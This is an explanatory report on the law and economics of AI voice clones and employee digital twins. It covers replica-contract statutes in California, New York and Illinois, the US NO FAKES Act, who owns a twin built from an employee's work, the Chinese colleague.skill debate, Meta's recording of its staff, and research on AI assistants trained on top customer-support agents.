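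China's Civil Code protects a person's voice in much the same way as their image. The court held that this protection extends to an AI voice if people can recognise whose it is, and that owning the recordings did not include the right to let others clone the speaker's voice. It ordered the media company and the software company to pay Ms Yin 250,000 yuan, about $35,000. She did not have to be famous to be protected. The companies could not rely on a copyright contract that never mentioned cloning, though one that did might well have changed the result.

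In 2025, Denmark's government proposed amending copyright law to bar anyone from publishing a realistic digital imitation of a person's appearance or voice without consent. The protection would cover everyone, not only performers, and last for 50 years after death. Parody and satire would generally remain legal. The government originally wanted the law to take effect on 31 March 2026, but it is unclear whether parliament has adopted it.

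The Danish draft would help a voice artist whose clone appears in advertisements. It would do much less for the insurance assessor, because it covers imitations of physical characteristics, such as a voice or a face, that are made available to the public. An employer could keep a text-based twin of her on its internal network without meeting either condition.

Britain has no equivalent right. Celebrities can sometimes sue for "passing off", but they must show that they have a commercial reputation and that the public was misled in a way that damaged it. Rihanna won such a case against the clothing chain Topshop, which had sold T-shirts with her picture on them. Gayanne Potter, whose voice became ScotRail's Iona, would have more difficulty. Few passengers know her name, and they do not choose a train because they think she has endorsed it.

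British performers also have rights over recordings of their performances, which could matter if a company copied those recordings for training without permission. But these rights do not clearly cover a clone's output, because a clone that speaks new words is not playing a recording. That leaves Potter with her contract and data protection law. Under the Beijing court's reasoning, ReadSpeaker's ownership of the recordings would not have been enough to let it clone her voice.

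Equity has been campaigning for a personality right, and the Musicians' Union has taken up the subject too. *Beyond Copyright*, written for the union by the legal scholar Hayleigh Bosher, examines why copyright may not be enough and how a personality right could give musicians more control over their image and voice. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to protect only people with a commercial reputation, as passing off does, or anyone whose voice can be recognised. Only the second would be of much use to someone like Potter.

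## When is a contract clause that licenses a replica unenforceable?

A worker's written consent largely protects a company from right-of-publicity claims, so companies usually ask for it in the worker's contract. Laws in California, New York and Illinois make some of these permissions unenforceable. The best known is California's AB 2602. The NO FAKES Act, a bill in the US Senate, would set stricter conditions nationwide.

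### California's three conditions

AB 2602 became the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 927*, which applies to contracts for "personal or professional services". A clause in such a contract is unenforceable only if all three of these conditions hold:

1. The clause allows the other side to make a digital replica of the person's voice or likeness and use it in place of work she would otherwise have done in person.
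2. The clause does not include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses.
3. The person had neither a lawyer nor a union of the kind the law describes.

A company can therefore rely on a vague clause if the performer had a suitable lawyer or union, and on a specific clause even if she had neither. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, and the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, both read the section this way.

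AB 2602 applies only to people who have signed a contract, and it determines whether the clause licensing a replica is enforceable. Someone who clones an actor's voice from her YouTube videos has no contract with her, so the law doesn't apply to him, though he may violate her right of publicity.

Some summaries get the conditions wrong too. Under California's bill, a clause would fail only if it lacked both a specific description and a represented performer. An analysis for the state Assembly first said that a clause needed both, then explained the rule correctly. The National Law Review's *New Year, New Protections for New York Artists and AI-Generated Replicas* (2025) also wrongly says that New York's law requires both. Illinois Senate Democrats said their state's law requires artists to have a lawyer or union and covers their pay, but the text requires neither representation nor payment.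 Under all three laws, an actor with no lawyer can validly agree to let her replica appear in three named commercials for no extra money.

A vague clause can be partly enforceable even if the worker had no lawyer or union representing them. California makes an exception for uses that are consistent with both the contract and the "fundamental character" of what the person recorded. Suppose a narrator records an audiobook and mispronounces a town's name. The publisher could probably use her replica to correct the word, but not to narrate another book. A publisher whose contract allowed "any use whatsoever" might argue that every use is consistent with it. A court would have good reason to reject this argument, because accepting it would make the vaguest clauses the easiest to enforce.

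The first condition could also cause disputes. If an advertiser uses an actor's replica to greet 50,000 customers by name, the advertiser might argue that nobody would have hired her to do that in person, so the replica has not taken the place of her work. The actor could reply that she would have recorded fewer greetings for a fee.

When a clause fails, the company loses its permission only for new replica performances recorded on or after 1 January 2025. The section doesn't limit when the contract was signed, so it appears to cover older contracts too. The rest of the contract stands, including any promise of exclusivity, so an actor who promised not to license her voice to a competitor might still have to keep that promise. The section sets no fine or damages, so she would need another claim, such as one under publicity law, to recover money.

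The law does not stop companies from training AI on performers' work. As first introduced, the California Legislature's *CA AB2602* also covered clauses that let a company use a person's voice and likeness to train generative AI, but the enacted section does not mention training. The Motion Picture Association, which represents film studios, had opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, and according to the Assembly analysis, a committee proposed adopting many of the association's amendments. It is unclear whether the association objected to the training provision.

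### What a lawyer or union changes

Under section 927, the performer's lawyer must have negotiated the replica licence for her, but need not have won any concessions. A lawyer who only read the contract and told the performer it looked normal would not be enough, and neither would an agent with no legal qualification. The commercial terms must also be clear and conspicuous in a document that the performer signs or initials.

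A union counts only if it represents workers who do the proposed work and its collective agreement expressly addresses the use of digital replicas. Members of a call-centre union whose agreement does not mention replicas would therefore have the same protection as non-members.

If a union qualifies, its agreement applies instead of the statute. This should benefit film actors, because the SAG-AFTRA agreement has stricter consent rules than the statute. But the statute does not require the agreement to protect workers, so one that addressed replicas by letting the employer use them freely would apparently also count.

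### What counts as a replica in each state

Under California law, a digital replica is a highly realistic computer-generated representation that people can readily identify as someone's voice or visual likeness. It must appear in a sound recording, image, audiovisual work or transmission. Either the person did not give the performance, or the company materially changed the character of the performance they gave. Ordinary remixing and remastering authorised by the copyright holder do not count. The law firm Proskauer thinks the definition could extend to video games, advertisements and text-to-speech services.

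New York's test is different. Under the New York State Senate's *Contracts for the creation and use of digital replicas* (2025), a simulation counts as a digital replica if a layperson could not readily distinguish it from the person's real voice or likeness. Many modern voice clones would probably qualify, since listeners often mistake them for real speech, but a recognisable copy that is obviously robotic would not.

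New York's conditions otherwise closely match California's, and Davis Wright Tremaine calls the two laws "substantially identical". However, New York's condition on lawyers is badly worded because it refers to a person who was "not" represented by a lawyer and to licensing terms that are "not" stated clearly. A company could argue that a vague clause is valid even if the performer had no lawyer, as long as its licensing terms are clear and she signed them separately. A court might prefer California's version, which requires both a lawyer and clear terms.

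Illinois acted first, in August 2024. The Illinois General Assembly's *Digital Voice and Likeness Protection Act* defines a replica as a representation of a person's "identity", a term that seems broader than voice or appearance. The replica must be in a sound recording or audiovisual work, and must be realistic enough for a reasonable observer to believe that the person gave the performance. A still photograph therefore apparently would not count, although it would in California. When a lawyer represents the person, the licence terms must be in a written agreement but, unlike in California, do not have to be conspicuous.

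The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0282* narrowed the state's law from 1 January 2026. It added an exception like California's for uses consistent with the contract and the original recording, and it limited the rule to new performances that a company records on or after that date. The original Act covered contracts signed after 9 August 2024, so it is uncertain whether an actor who signed a vague clause that autumn can still challenge a replica performance from 2025.

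### Three clauses

Suppose a furniture company in Los Angeles hires an actor for a day to film a commercial. Her contract allows the company to "create and use digital replicas of the performer's voice and likeness in all media, for any purpose, forever". She has no lawyer, and no union agreement covers the job. Six months later, the company uses her replica in a mattress commercial instead of hiring her again.

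All three of California's conditions hold. The replica replaces a day of her work, "any purpose" does not describe a use, and nobody negotiated for her. The company might rely on the exception for uses consistent with the contract, but a mattress commercial goes well beyond correcting or finishing the one she filmed. The clause is therefore probably unenforceable for the new commercial, though the company keeps whatever rights it has in the original.

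If a lawyer had negotiated the same clause for her, stated the fee clearly and had her initial it, the third condition would not hold, and the clause would be enforceable under section 927 no matter how vague it was or how long it lasted. California evidently relies on lawyers to protect performers from bad terms. A lawyer may be able to do that for an actor the company particularly wants, but will do less for a newcomer the company can easily replace.

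In the third contract, a call-centre worker with no lawyer or union gives her employer a licence to "record, model and reproduce the employee's work style and communications". The employer uses her chat logs to build an employee digital twin that answers customers in writing, using her explanations, her order of questions and her way of calming people down.

Section 927 probably does not apply, because the twin has neither her voice nor her face. California's definition specifies a "visual likeness". New York's uses only the word "likeness", and a lawyer could argue that this covers a style of writing. But the statute compares the simulation with the person's "authentic voice or likeness", which suggests something people see or hear. The Illinois definition requires sound or moving pictures. These three laws would therefore leave her clause in force, even though it is as vague as the actor's.

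| | All-media grant, no lawyer | Same grant, negotiated by a lawyer | "Work style and communications" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a voice or likeness replica replace work in person? | Yes | Yes | No, if the twin only writes |
| Is a specific description missing? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is a qualifying lawyer or union missing? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Result in California | Probably unenforceable for new performances | Enforceable under section 927 | Probably outside the law |

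The call-centre worker would be in a better position if her employer used recordings of her calls to give the twin her voice. The employer would have to argue that "communications" includes permission to clone her voice. If a court disagreed, the employer would have no permission. If the court agreed, the clause would license a voice replica without describing its uses, and would probably fail for the same reasons as the actor's clause. California's law covers only a "fixed" performance, which usually means a recorded one, so the employer might claim that the law doesn't cover live conversations, but that argument would be weak if the call centre recorded them.

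Employers can also avoid all three laws by training a pooled model on hundreds of workers' calls, as long as the model does not sound like any one worker.

### The NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES bill introduced on 20 May 2026 was the fourth version in about three years, according to a law firm's summary, Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The Senate Judiciary Committee then replaced the bill's text and reported it to the full Senate on 24 June. The reported version, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), would give every person a federal property right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. A living person could license this right but not transfer it outright, and could not lose it to creditors in bankruptcy.

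A licence from a living adult would have to be in writing, carry that person's own signature and include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. It could last no more than ten years. The version introduced in May would have let an authorised representative, such as an actor's agent, sign instead, but the committee removed that option for adults. A licence for anyone under 18 would need a court's approval, could last no more than five years and would end when the person turned 18.

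Both of the actor's clauses would fail under these rules, because the bill makes no exception for people with lawyers. The furniture company would have to say how it intended to use her replica. If it described a series of commercials but claimed the right to make them forever, the licence would presumably be valid for the first ten years, since the bill makes licences valid "only to the extent that" they stay within the limit. After the licence expired, the company could keep showing commercials it had already made, on the terms of the licence, but it would need a new licence to make more.

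A licence would be exempt from all these rules, including the ten-year limit, if a union agreement governs it and addresses digital replicas. SAG-AFTRA and the studios could therefore keep their own system of consent. As in California, the exemption would not depend on how well the agreement protects the union's members.

The bill would not help the call-centre worker with her text-based twin, because it defines a replica in almost the same way as California does. It would also make a company liable only for replicas that it makes available to the public, so an employer that used an employee's cloned voice solely in internal training videos would probably not be liable.

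A company that released an unauthorised replica would usually owe the person $25,000 per work, or her losses plus the profits from the replica, whichever was greater. She would have three years to sue from when she discovered the replica or should have discovered it, a much more generous deadline than New York's. She would have to prove that the company knew the use was unauthorised or deliberately avoided finding out, so a company with a signed but invalid licence might argue that it honestly believed it had permission.

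The committee also added a defence for a "purely coincidental" resemblance to someone who is not publicly known or whose voice has no commercial value. This partly addresses the concern about chance resemblance that Judge Oetken raised in the Lovo case. The defence shouldn't protect a company that used the worker's own recordings to build the replica.

The bill would still leave a large gap because it applies to conduct under a licence only if the parties signed the licence after the bill became law. As far as federal law is concerned, a company could therefore keep relying on a perpetual licence it obtained the day before the bill became law.

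State replica laws would mostly remain in force under the bill. It would override state claims over digital replicas in "an expressive work", an undefined term that presumably includes films and songs, but it preserves claims under state laws that existed on 2 January 2025. The contract laws of California and New York took effect one day earlier, and the original Illinois Act dates from 2024. Even without that exception, the bill might not override these laws, because it applies to "causes of action" (grounds for suing), whereas they give a worker a defence against a contract clause. States would have much less freedom to create new claims over replicas in films.

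### The vote and the objections

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill by a unanimous voice vote on 18 June 2026, according to Donaldson (2026), a lawyer at Holland & Knight. *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*, by the lobbying firm Cogent Strategies, reports that three Republicans, Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt, nevertheless raised concerns about free speech. Alex Padilla, a Democrat, pointed to the obligations the bill would place on digital platforms.

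On 30 September Marsha Blackburn, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which avoids a formal vote but lets a single senator block a bill. Cruz objected. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which draws on Politico, he asked whether the bill might apply to AI-generated images like those President Trump shares, or to satire from sites like The Onion. He had voted for the bill in committee, and he offered to work with Blackburn on it. The Senate could still pass the bill after his objection, but there was no sign by 5 December 2026 that it had.

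Blackburn replied that the bill does not threaten free speech and is a tool against online scams. Chris Coons, the other lead sponsor, called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is", citing its hearings and bipartisan support. Neither reply directly addresses Cruz's examples, but the bill partly does, by exempting news, commentary, satire and parody, as well as documentaries that do not give a false impression that the person took part.

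These exemptions may be less useful in practice, because a platform would have to decide quickly whether they applied. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that a platform would have to take down an unlicensed deepfake as soon as feasible after receiving a valid notice, and that sites built around users' uploads would also have to remove matching copies uploaded later. A platform that had made no good-faith effort to comply could owe up to $750,000 per work. The bill sets no penalty for removing lawful speech, so a cautious company would tend to remove too much.

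The person who posted the material could dispute the removal, but would need a notary to witness a handwritten signature. The Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, from the adult entertainment industry's trade association, points out that existing copyright rules accept an electronic signature. Even then, the platform could choose whether to restore the material, and would have to wait at least 14 days before doing so. The main safeguard is a penalty of at least $25,000 for knowingly sending a false notice, which includes sending one without considering the exemptions in good faith. That should deter some abuse, but a satirist would have to sue to collect the penalty. A takedown notice could, however, spare a voice artist the cost of a lawsuit to remove an advertisement that uses her clone.

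The licence rules have a weakness that matters more to ordinary workers. A company could write a specific ten-year licence into its standard terms and require every new employee or freelancer to sign. The bill does not require a separate signature, independent advice or payment for the licence, and it does not stop an employer from rejecting people who refuse. The SAG-AFTRA film agreement limits what a studio may ask for at the time of hiring, but the bill has no equivalent limits.

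Senator Marsha Blackburn has presented the bill as protection against people who exploit a voice "without permission" (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, 2026). That doesn't answer this objection, because the worker would have given written permission. She would at least learn from the required description what she was agreeing to, and she could reconsider when the ten-year limit expired. By then the company might already have made all the recordings it needed, and the bill would let it keep using them.

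## Can an employer own a replica built from an employee's work?

The contract laws of California, New York and Illinois probably do not cover a digital twin that only writes, so an employer's claim to one depends on copyright, trade secret law and the employment contract. No court was known to have ruled by 5 December 2026 on who owns an employee's digital twin. Andrew Bratt, an employment lawyer at Gowling WLG, asked in 2026 when a twin becomes more than "an employer-owned repository of knowledge", and wrote that the question was not yet settled in law.

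### The employer's case

An American employer's best claim is to the work the replica is built from, because the work-made-for-hire rule gives it the copyright in what an employee writes for her job. The law firm KJK notes that ownership of almost everything else is transferred by agreement or company policy. The engineers who build the replica are usually employees too, so the employer also owns any software or instructions they write for it, without having to show that the copied employee wrote any part of the replica.

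Trade secret law can protect a method as well as the words that describe it. The Massachusetts statute, for example, lists methods, techniques and processes. The information must be valuable because competitors don't generally know it, and the company must have made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. An insurer's unpublished procedure for spotting staged car accidents could qualify.

The employer must also show that the secret belongs to it and not to the employee who worked it out. Written Description (2025), a law blog, gives two common grounds: the employee assigned the secret by contract, or the company hired her to invent it. Many employment contracts assign inventions and know-how to the employer and add a duty of confidentiality. A company could argue that these terms cover the methods its twin has learned, even if the person who drafted them did not know about twins.

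The employer's control of its computer systems also helps its claim to own a replica. Beck Reed Riden's *Who Owns an AI-Generated Trade Secret?* argues that the most likely owner of a trade secret generated by AI is the company that deploys the system, maintains the computers and keeps the results confidential. The firm bases this on an analogy with employment, because the statutes don't address the question, and it expects contracts to settle most cases. It warns that some AI suppliers keep the right to train on whatever customers put in. An employer that uploads an employee's files to such a supplier could lose the secrecy its claim depends on.

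IPWatchdog's *AI is Raising the Stakes on Intellectual Capital and IP Rights* (2026) advises firms to list their tacit knowledge (know-how that people use without writing it down) and protect it legally before competitors protect theirs. It also warns that systems that only monitor staff will provoke resistance and may miss deeper expertise.

### What leaves with the worker

Courts in all fifty states hold that an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience cannot be a trade secret, according to *The General Knowledge, Skill, and Experience Paradox* (Hrdy, 2019). The rule lets people take the skills they gain in one job to another. In a Massachusetts case, a product-testing company sued former salespeople for using "secret" information about which customers it had good relations with. The judge ruled for the salespeople, reasoning that if such knowledge were confidential, no salesman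 could ever work for a competitor.

*Distinguishing Employees' "General Skill or Knowledge" From Protectable Trade Secrets* (Bombard and Santeusanio, 2018) identifies four factors that Massachusetts judges commonly consider when separating an employee's general skill or knowledge from trade secrets. No court in the state has set out a single test.

| Factor | Ruling for the worker | Ruling for the employer |
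|---|---|---|
| Experience before the job | A manager already understood the data system his employer claimed (1980) | Staff had never seen a machine for combining shoe cloth before they were hired (1946) |
| Part in developing the secret | A scientist's own research had led the company's work on conductive plastics (1981) | None cited |
| Finished or only an idea | The same scientist left with goals that nobody had yet achieved (1981) | The shoe-cloth machine was already in production (1946) |
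| Memory or documents | A toy maker's employee took no papers (1935) | Five employees took sales histories and cost books (2010) |

Building a twin could weaken an employee's position on two of these factors. Before the twin exists, much of her method may be habits that nobody has recorded. Afterwards, the employer can point to a finished system in daily use and to files that describe the method. If she leaves with a copy of those files, she has taken documents, even though they describe her own way of working. Relying on memory would be safer but not completely safe, because Massachusetts's highest court held in 1972 that a former employee's memory can also contain confidential information.

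Hrdy argues that many courts misapply the rule by asking only whether people outside the company know the information, or whether the employee knew it before she was hired. Under that test, a court could treat a technique she developed on the job as the company's secret, even if she needs it to keep working in her profession. Murphy (2021), in *How Can A Departing Employee Misappropriate Their Own Creative Outputs?*, proposes extending the exclusion expressly to employees' own creative outputs, which would help employees whose former employers claim methods they devised.

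But even a generous version of the rule would not give the employee the twin or require the employer to stop using what it has recorded. The rule only limits what an employer can stop her from doing after she leaves.

An employee can also argue that the work-made-for-hire rule does not cover a model of how she decides, because the model is not a "work" she produced. A claims assessor, for example, writes reports, and software later finds patterns in them. Her way of deciding is not a work either, because copyright excludes methods. This is a good answer to an employer that claims to own her judgement because it owns her reports. But the employer still has the model it built and stores, and she would need some other right to take it away.

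Jurcys, Greenwald and colleagues (2024) argue in *Who Owns My AI Twin?* that people should be the moral and legal owners of their AI twins because developers build them from personal data. This would give an assessor a claim to her twin. But her files are also full of personal data about customers and colleagues, who could claim a share of the twin on the same reasoning. The argument therefore works better for a twin made from someone's diary than for one made at work.

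An employee's rights are clearer when the replica has her voice or face. The nearest precedent is from 2024, when the Beijing Internet Court ruled that owning a voice artist's recordings did not include the right to clone her voice. That ruling is harder to apply to a text-based replica, which has no recognisable voice.

### One departing employee

Suppose Maria, a claims assessor, leaves an insurance company in Boston for a competitor. The insurer has fine-tuned a language model on eight years of her emails and reports, and staff and customers can "ask Maria". Her contract assigns her inventions and work product to the insurer but does not mention AI.

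The insurer owns the copyright in the emails she wrote as part of her job, but not in a message she sent to her sister from the same account or in a customer's letter, even though it stores both. In Britain or the European Union, she would also have data protection rights over the work emails.

Ownership of the fine-tuned model is less certain. The insurer may have only a licence to the original model. Mondaq's *Can You Keep an AI Secret?* explains that copyright does not cover functional aspects of an AI system, such as its architecture or training methods, and DLA Piper expects disputes over whether a model's weights can be a trade secret. Still, the insurer has the weights, and neither copyright nor the general skill rule gives Maria an obvious way to make it delete them. The insurer will probably keep the model and compete for customers with Maria, who can still use her skill.

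Maria is more likely to get back her name than anything else. As long as customers in New York can "ask Maria", the state's publicity law probably requires her written consent, and a clause about inventions and work product is a weak substitute for that consent.

The reports that the twin writes after Maria leaves may have no copyright owner. American copyright requires a human author, so material generated solely by AI does not qualify. *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, an article in the South Carolina Law Review, proposes trade secret law as the way to keep such material out of the public domain. The insurer can use the reports and keep them confidential, but it could not bring a copyright claim against a competitor that lawfully obtained one and copied it. If another assessor rewrote a report, the insurer could own the copyright in the assessor's additions. Maria would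 have no claim to new reports that copied only her method. She would not normally be to blame for their mistakes either, since Bratt expects employers to remain responsible for decisions made in their workplaces.

None of these answers comes from a case about a twin. A judge could decide, for instance, that an employer exploits a former employee's professional identity by continuing to use her twin. Bratt raises this argument but doesn't predict whether it would succeed.

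### Colleague.skill

China has had the most public argument over these questions. On 30 March 2026, Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old engineer at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, published colleague.skill, which he had built in four hours. The software turns a colleague's chat logs and documents into instructions for an AI agent. More than 10,000 users of the software-sharing site GitHub starred it within five days, and about 18,500 had done so by late May. Its slogan was a promise to turn "cold farewells into warm Skills".

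Zhou said he wanted to preserve the knowledge a team loses when someone leaves. The software stores a person's working methods and communication style in separate files, and an agent can use the first without the second, which could matter in an ownership dispute. An employer has a fairly strong claim to a list of checks for reviewing code, because it looks much like a company manual, but has less claim to a description of how someone jokes or avoids blame and less need for it.

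Zhou and colleagues recommend that people explicitly agree to take part, that companies limit what they collect and how long they keep it, and that nobody be forced to use the system. The software can't enforce this advice, so a manager with a folder of old messages can make a replica without telling the person who wrote them.

The Shandong gaming company that kept an AI copy of a former employee had asked the employee first. City News Service's *The Employee Quit But Her AI Clone Didn't* (2026) describes the employee as a woman who worked in human resources and found the idea "kind of fun", while Hou refers to a man. A colleague called the copy "a bit dumb" and said it could handle only simple instructions, which suggests the company had gained an assistant for routine enquiries more than a replacement for the employee.

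Chinese lawyers then debated what would happen if a company did not ask for consent. Most of them distinguish an employee's work products from their personal traits and data. In *AI replicas of workers spark debate on cyber immortality* (Chen, 2026), Meng Zedong of Yingke Law Firm says a company owns the drawings and plans its employees produce as part of their duties, but that their reasoning, communication habits and experience belong to their private lives. You Yunting, a Shanghai intellectual property lawyer, similarly says in Caixin Global's *Chinese Firm Uses Employee Data to Build AI Worker* (2026) that companies can claim work products but need consent to train AI on personal chat logs, emails or behavioural data.

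This distinction is hard to apply because an email can be both a work product and a record of how someone thinks. Under China's Personal Information Protection Law, an employer that cites its needs as an employer to justify using personal data must show that the use is necessary for managing staff. Running the payroll clearly qualifies. *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry on Working*, by Luo, Tang and Han, reports that legal experts disagree about whether training a replica of a former employee also qualifies. Yu Zehui, a lawyer they interviewed, said that a clause giving the company all work products does not automatically let it use someone's personal information or personality traits for training indefinitely.

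Wang Yegang, a law professor in Beijing, said that people who find they have been copied can demand deletion of the data, destruction of the model, an apology and compensation. Fu Jian, a lawyer in Henan, warned that training on such data without proper consent could bring up to seven years in prison. These are opinions about how existing law might apply, and neither cited a conviction or judgment over an employee's twin. Chen Tianhao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, said that tacit knowledge should in principle belong to the individual but that China probably needs new regulations to mark the boundary.

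Even a worker with good legal arguments may struggle to prove her case. She loses access to the company's systems on the day she leaves, and Yu says that many companies won't admit whose data they used. Li Yao, the pseudonym of a former video editor, learned from old colleagues that her employer was still using a clone of her voice nearly a year after she resigned. She now spends evenings scrolling through short advertisements to collect evidence, and new versions soon replace the ones that platforms delete. She can at least recognise her own voice, whereas a worker whose old emails were used to build a twin might never notice that it was using her methods.

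A Hangzhou court has given Chinese workers some protection against a different risk, losing their jobs to AI. It upheld a ruling that a technology company had unlawfully dismissed a worker, identified only as Zhou, in a dispute over whether replacement by AI justified the dismissal. OPB's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026) reports that the court did not consider the company's reasons to be downsizing or operational difficulty. The decision did not address who owns a replica.

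### Hollowed-out documents

Some Chinese companies now ask current employees to write "skills", files of instructions that let an AI agent do parts of their jobs. Within about a week of colleague.skill becoming popular, Deng Xiaoxian, an AI product manager with a law degree, released anti-distillation.skill to help employees resist such requests. It rewrites a document so that it still looks professional but no longer contains the useful knowledge, and keeps the full version as a private backup.

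China Daily tested it on advice about writing feature articles. The original advice was to open with a specific scene in which a character's words or decisions reveal the theme. The rewritten advice was only that an opening can take different forms, depending on the effect the writer wants. Another developer made keep-a-hand.skill, which helps workers decide what to hand over. It gives the company standardised procedures and holds back the parts of the work that depend on judgement and creativity.

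These tools work because an employer cannot easily tell what an expert has left out. Using them could also get the expert into trouble. An employee who presents a document stripped of important details as her best effort is misleading her employer. A private backup full of company procedures is the kind of document that counted against departing workers in Massachusetts.

An employee in Britain may do better to refuse openly to help create a twin. Brennan thinks refusing is unlikely to be a fundamental breach of contract unless the contract clearly requires cooperation. An employer that tries to make the employee cooperate without a legal basis risks a claim for constructive dismissal, in which an employee resigns and argues that the employer's conduct forced her to.

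### Recording a whole workforce

Large employers can copy many workers at once. In April 2026 Meta told its American staff that it was installing software to record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in a list of work applications and websites, and to take occasional screenshots. Meta wanted the data to train AI agents. Allwork.Space's *Meta To Track Employee Keystrokes, Mouse Movements To Train AI Models* (2026) reports that Meta said it would not use the recordings to assess performance.

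Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. Meta's Model Capability Initiative was meant to teach models ordinary computer skills, such as choosing from drop-down menus. Any resulting model would probably combine many employees' data and resemble no individual employee, so a right to one's own replica would not have helped the staff much.

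Meta's employees objected anyway. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that Meta gave them no way to opt out at first, and that more than 1,800 eventually signed a petition against the programme. They worried about passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that Meta would use the data to replace them. In June the company let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time.

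Later that month an employee discovered that people across the company could open the collected data. Quartz (2026) reports that the data included private conversations, performance information and, by one employee's account, tax and medical records. Meta said it had no indication that anyone had improperly accessed the data, and suspended the programme while it investigated. Bosworth admitted that the programme had not met the standards in its own privacy review, according to *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*.

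Business Standard reported in September that the programme was still suspended, two months after Meta halted it. Meta had not said whether it trained a model on the recordings, but indicated that taking part would be optional if the programme returned. Employees won that concession through a petition and an embarrassing leak, without any ruling on who owned the data.

Other firms have made narrower systems. A software engineer at a Seattle cloud company told Luo and colleagues that his team had turned its shared experience and security rules into skills that perform the first check on new code. He stressed that the skills did not copy a specific person. An employer has a stronger claim to such a system than to a twin, because the methods came from many people and the team wrote them down for the company's use.

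### Clauses for each side

None of the human resources directors interviewed by Bloor Research, a British technology research firm, felt ready for disputes over AI twins. Senior HR leaders told the firm, "We have no idea how to contract for this." Daryl Plummer of the research firm Gartner has predicted that within three years, 70 per cent of new employee contracts will include licensing and fair use clauses for AI versions of staff, according to *Protecting Digital Personas*, an article from SHRM, an American association of HR professionals.

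Lawyers advise employers not to rely on their existing clauses. Bratt recommends that contracts and AI policies settle who owns the twin, what the employer may use it for, and what happens when the employee leaves. Kelly Dobbs Bunting, an employment lawyer at Greenberg Traurig, told SHRM that she expects employers to start by widening executives' work-for-hire clauses to cover AI personas, then extend similar terms to other staff. She thinks a general acknowledgement in an employee handbook typically doesn't bind employees to give up rights this important. Employers would probably need a separate agreement with clear notice and voluntary consent.

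A contract that calls a twin a "work made for hire" may not make it one, because the label cannot turn a person's judgement into a copyright work. An employer would be safer having the employee assign whatever rights she has in the twin and license, in writing, any use of her name, voice or face. Brennan's advice on refusal suggests adding a term that requires the employee to cooperate, which many employees would have good reason to resist.

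The employee needs different terms. SHRM suggests that companies let staff opt in, share revenue if they use a twin after the employee leaves, limit the twin to tasks consistent with the employee's role, and forbid uses that could damage the employee's reputation. Brennan expects some employees to ask for payments based on use or for better redundancy terms. Maria would also have benefited from an end date, a ban on using her name after she left, and a clause confirming that her general skills remained hers even if the insurer had recorded them. She would have had more bargaining power before the insurer trained the model.

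Some proposals go further and let the worker keep the twin. SHRM raises the possibility of employees owning part of their twins or moving them between employers. Under Bloor's scheme for its own staff, employees own their twins and the company pays for access. If Maria had worked under such terms, she could have taken her twin to the competitor and charged for its use there.

She could not have taken the insurer's secrets with it, however, because owning a twin does not give an employee ownership of the customer files and confidential procedures inside it. Any company that copies Bloor's scheme therefore has to decide what a departing employee must remove. Removal is manageable if the twin is a text file that both sides can read and edit, but much harder if it is a fine-tuned model, because nobody can simply open the weights and delete the insurer's information.

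## Who gains when a firm trains AI on its best workers?

Even if the law lets an insurer keep a model of Maria's work, who profits from it depends on how much the model adds to the insurer's output and whether the insurer still needs people like her. Economists have studied these questions most closely in customer support, where companies record almost every conversation and can measure each agent's results.

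### Learning from the best agents

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) followed 5,172 agents who handled customer support for a large American company that sells business software. Most worked in the Philippines, answering small firms' technical questions by text chat. From autumn 2020 the company gave about 1,600 of the agents an AI assistant that suggested replies and linked to relevant documents. Agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions.

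An AI supplier built the assistant by fine-tuning GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on past chats labelled with results such as whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took. The supplier gave extra weight to chats by top performers. Good agents do many things that are hard to put in a manual, such as asking more questions before they propose a solution, and the model could learn these habits from examples. Because it learned from many agents' chats together, it did not replicate any one agent.

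The company introduced the assistant gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with similar agents who didn't. The assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 per cent on average. The least skilled fifth of agents improved by 36 per cent, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it.

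With the assistant, the best agents solved a slightly smaller share of their customers' problems, and their satisfaction scores fell a little. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant distracted them, or led them to accept an adequate reply when they could have written a better one. That could eventually make the assistant worse too, because its supplier uses top agents' chats for further training. The researchers found no sign of this during the study.

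Weaker agents also began to write more like stronger ones. The similarity between the two groups' messages rose from 0.55 to 0.61, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. This fits the idea that the assistant spread the best agents' methods, though changes in what customers asked about could explain part of the increase.

### Pay and jobs

The agents generally earned an hourly wage plus bonuses for meeting targets, such as a number of chats per hour. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20 to 40 per cent of a typical agent's pay. Novices who became faster may therefore have earned more, but the researchers had no pay records to confirm this. They also warn that companies commonly raise targets when too many agents meet them. If that happened, a novice could solve a third more problems for the same bonus.

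The best agents had little to gain from these bonuses because their productivity hardly changed. The scheme, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe it, did not reward agents for chats that improved the model. They point out that top agents now produce training data as well as solving problems, which makes them more valuable to the company. They think pay that encourages people to contribute to training "could be important" in future. One manager told them that some contact centres already ask skilled agents to review the AI's suggestions and write better ones.

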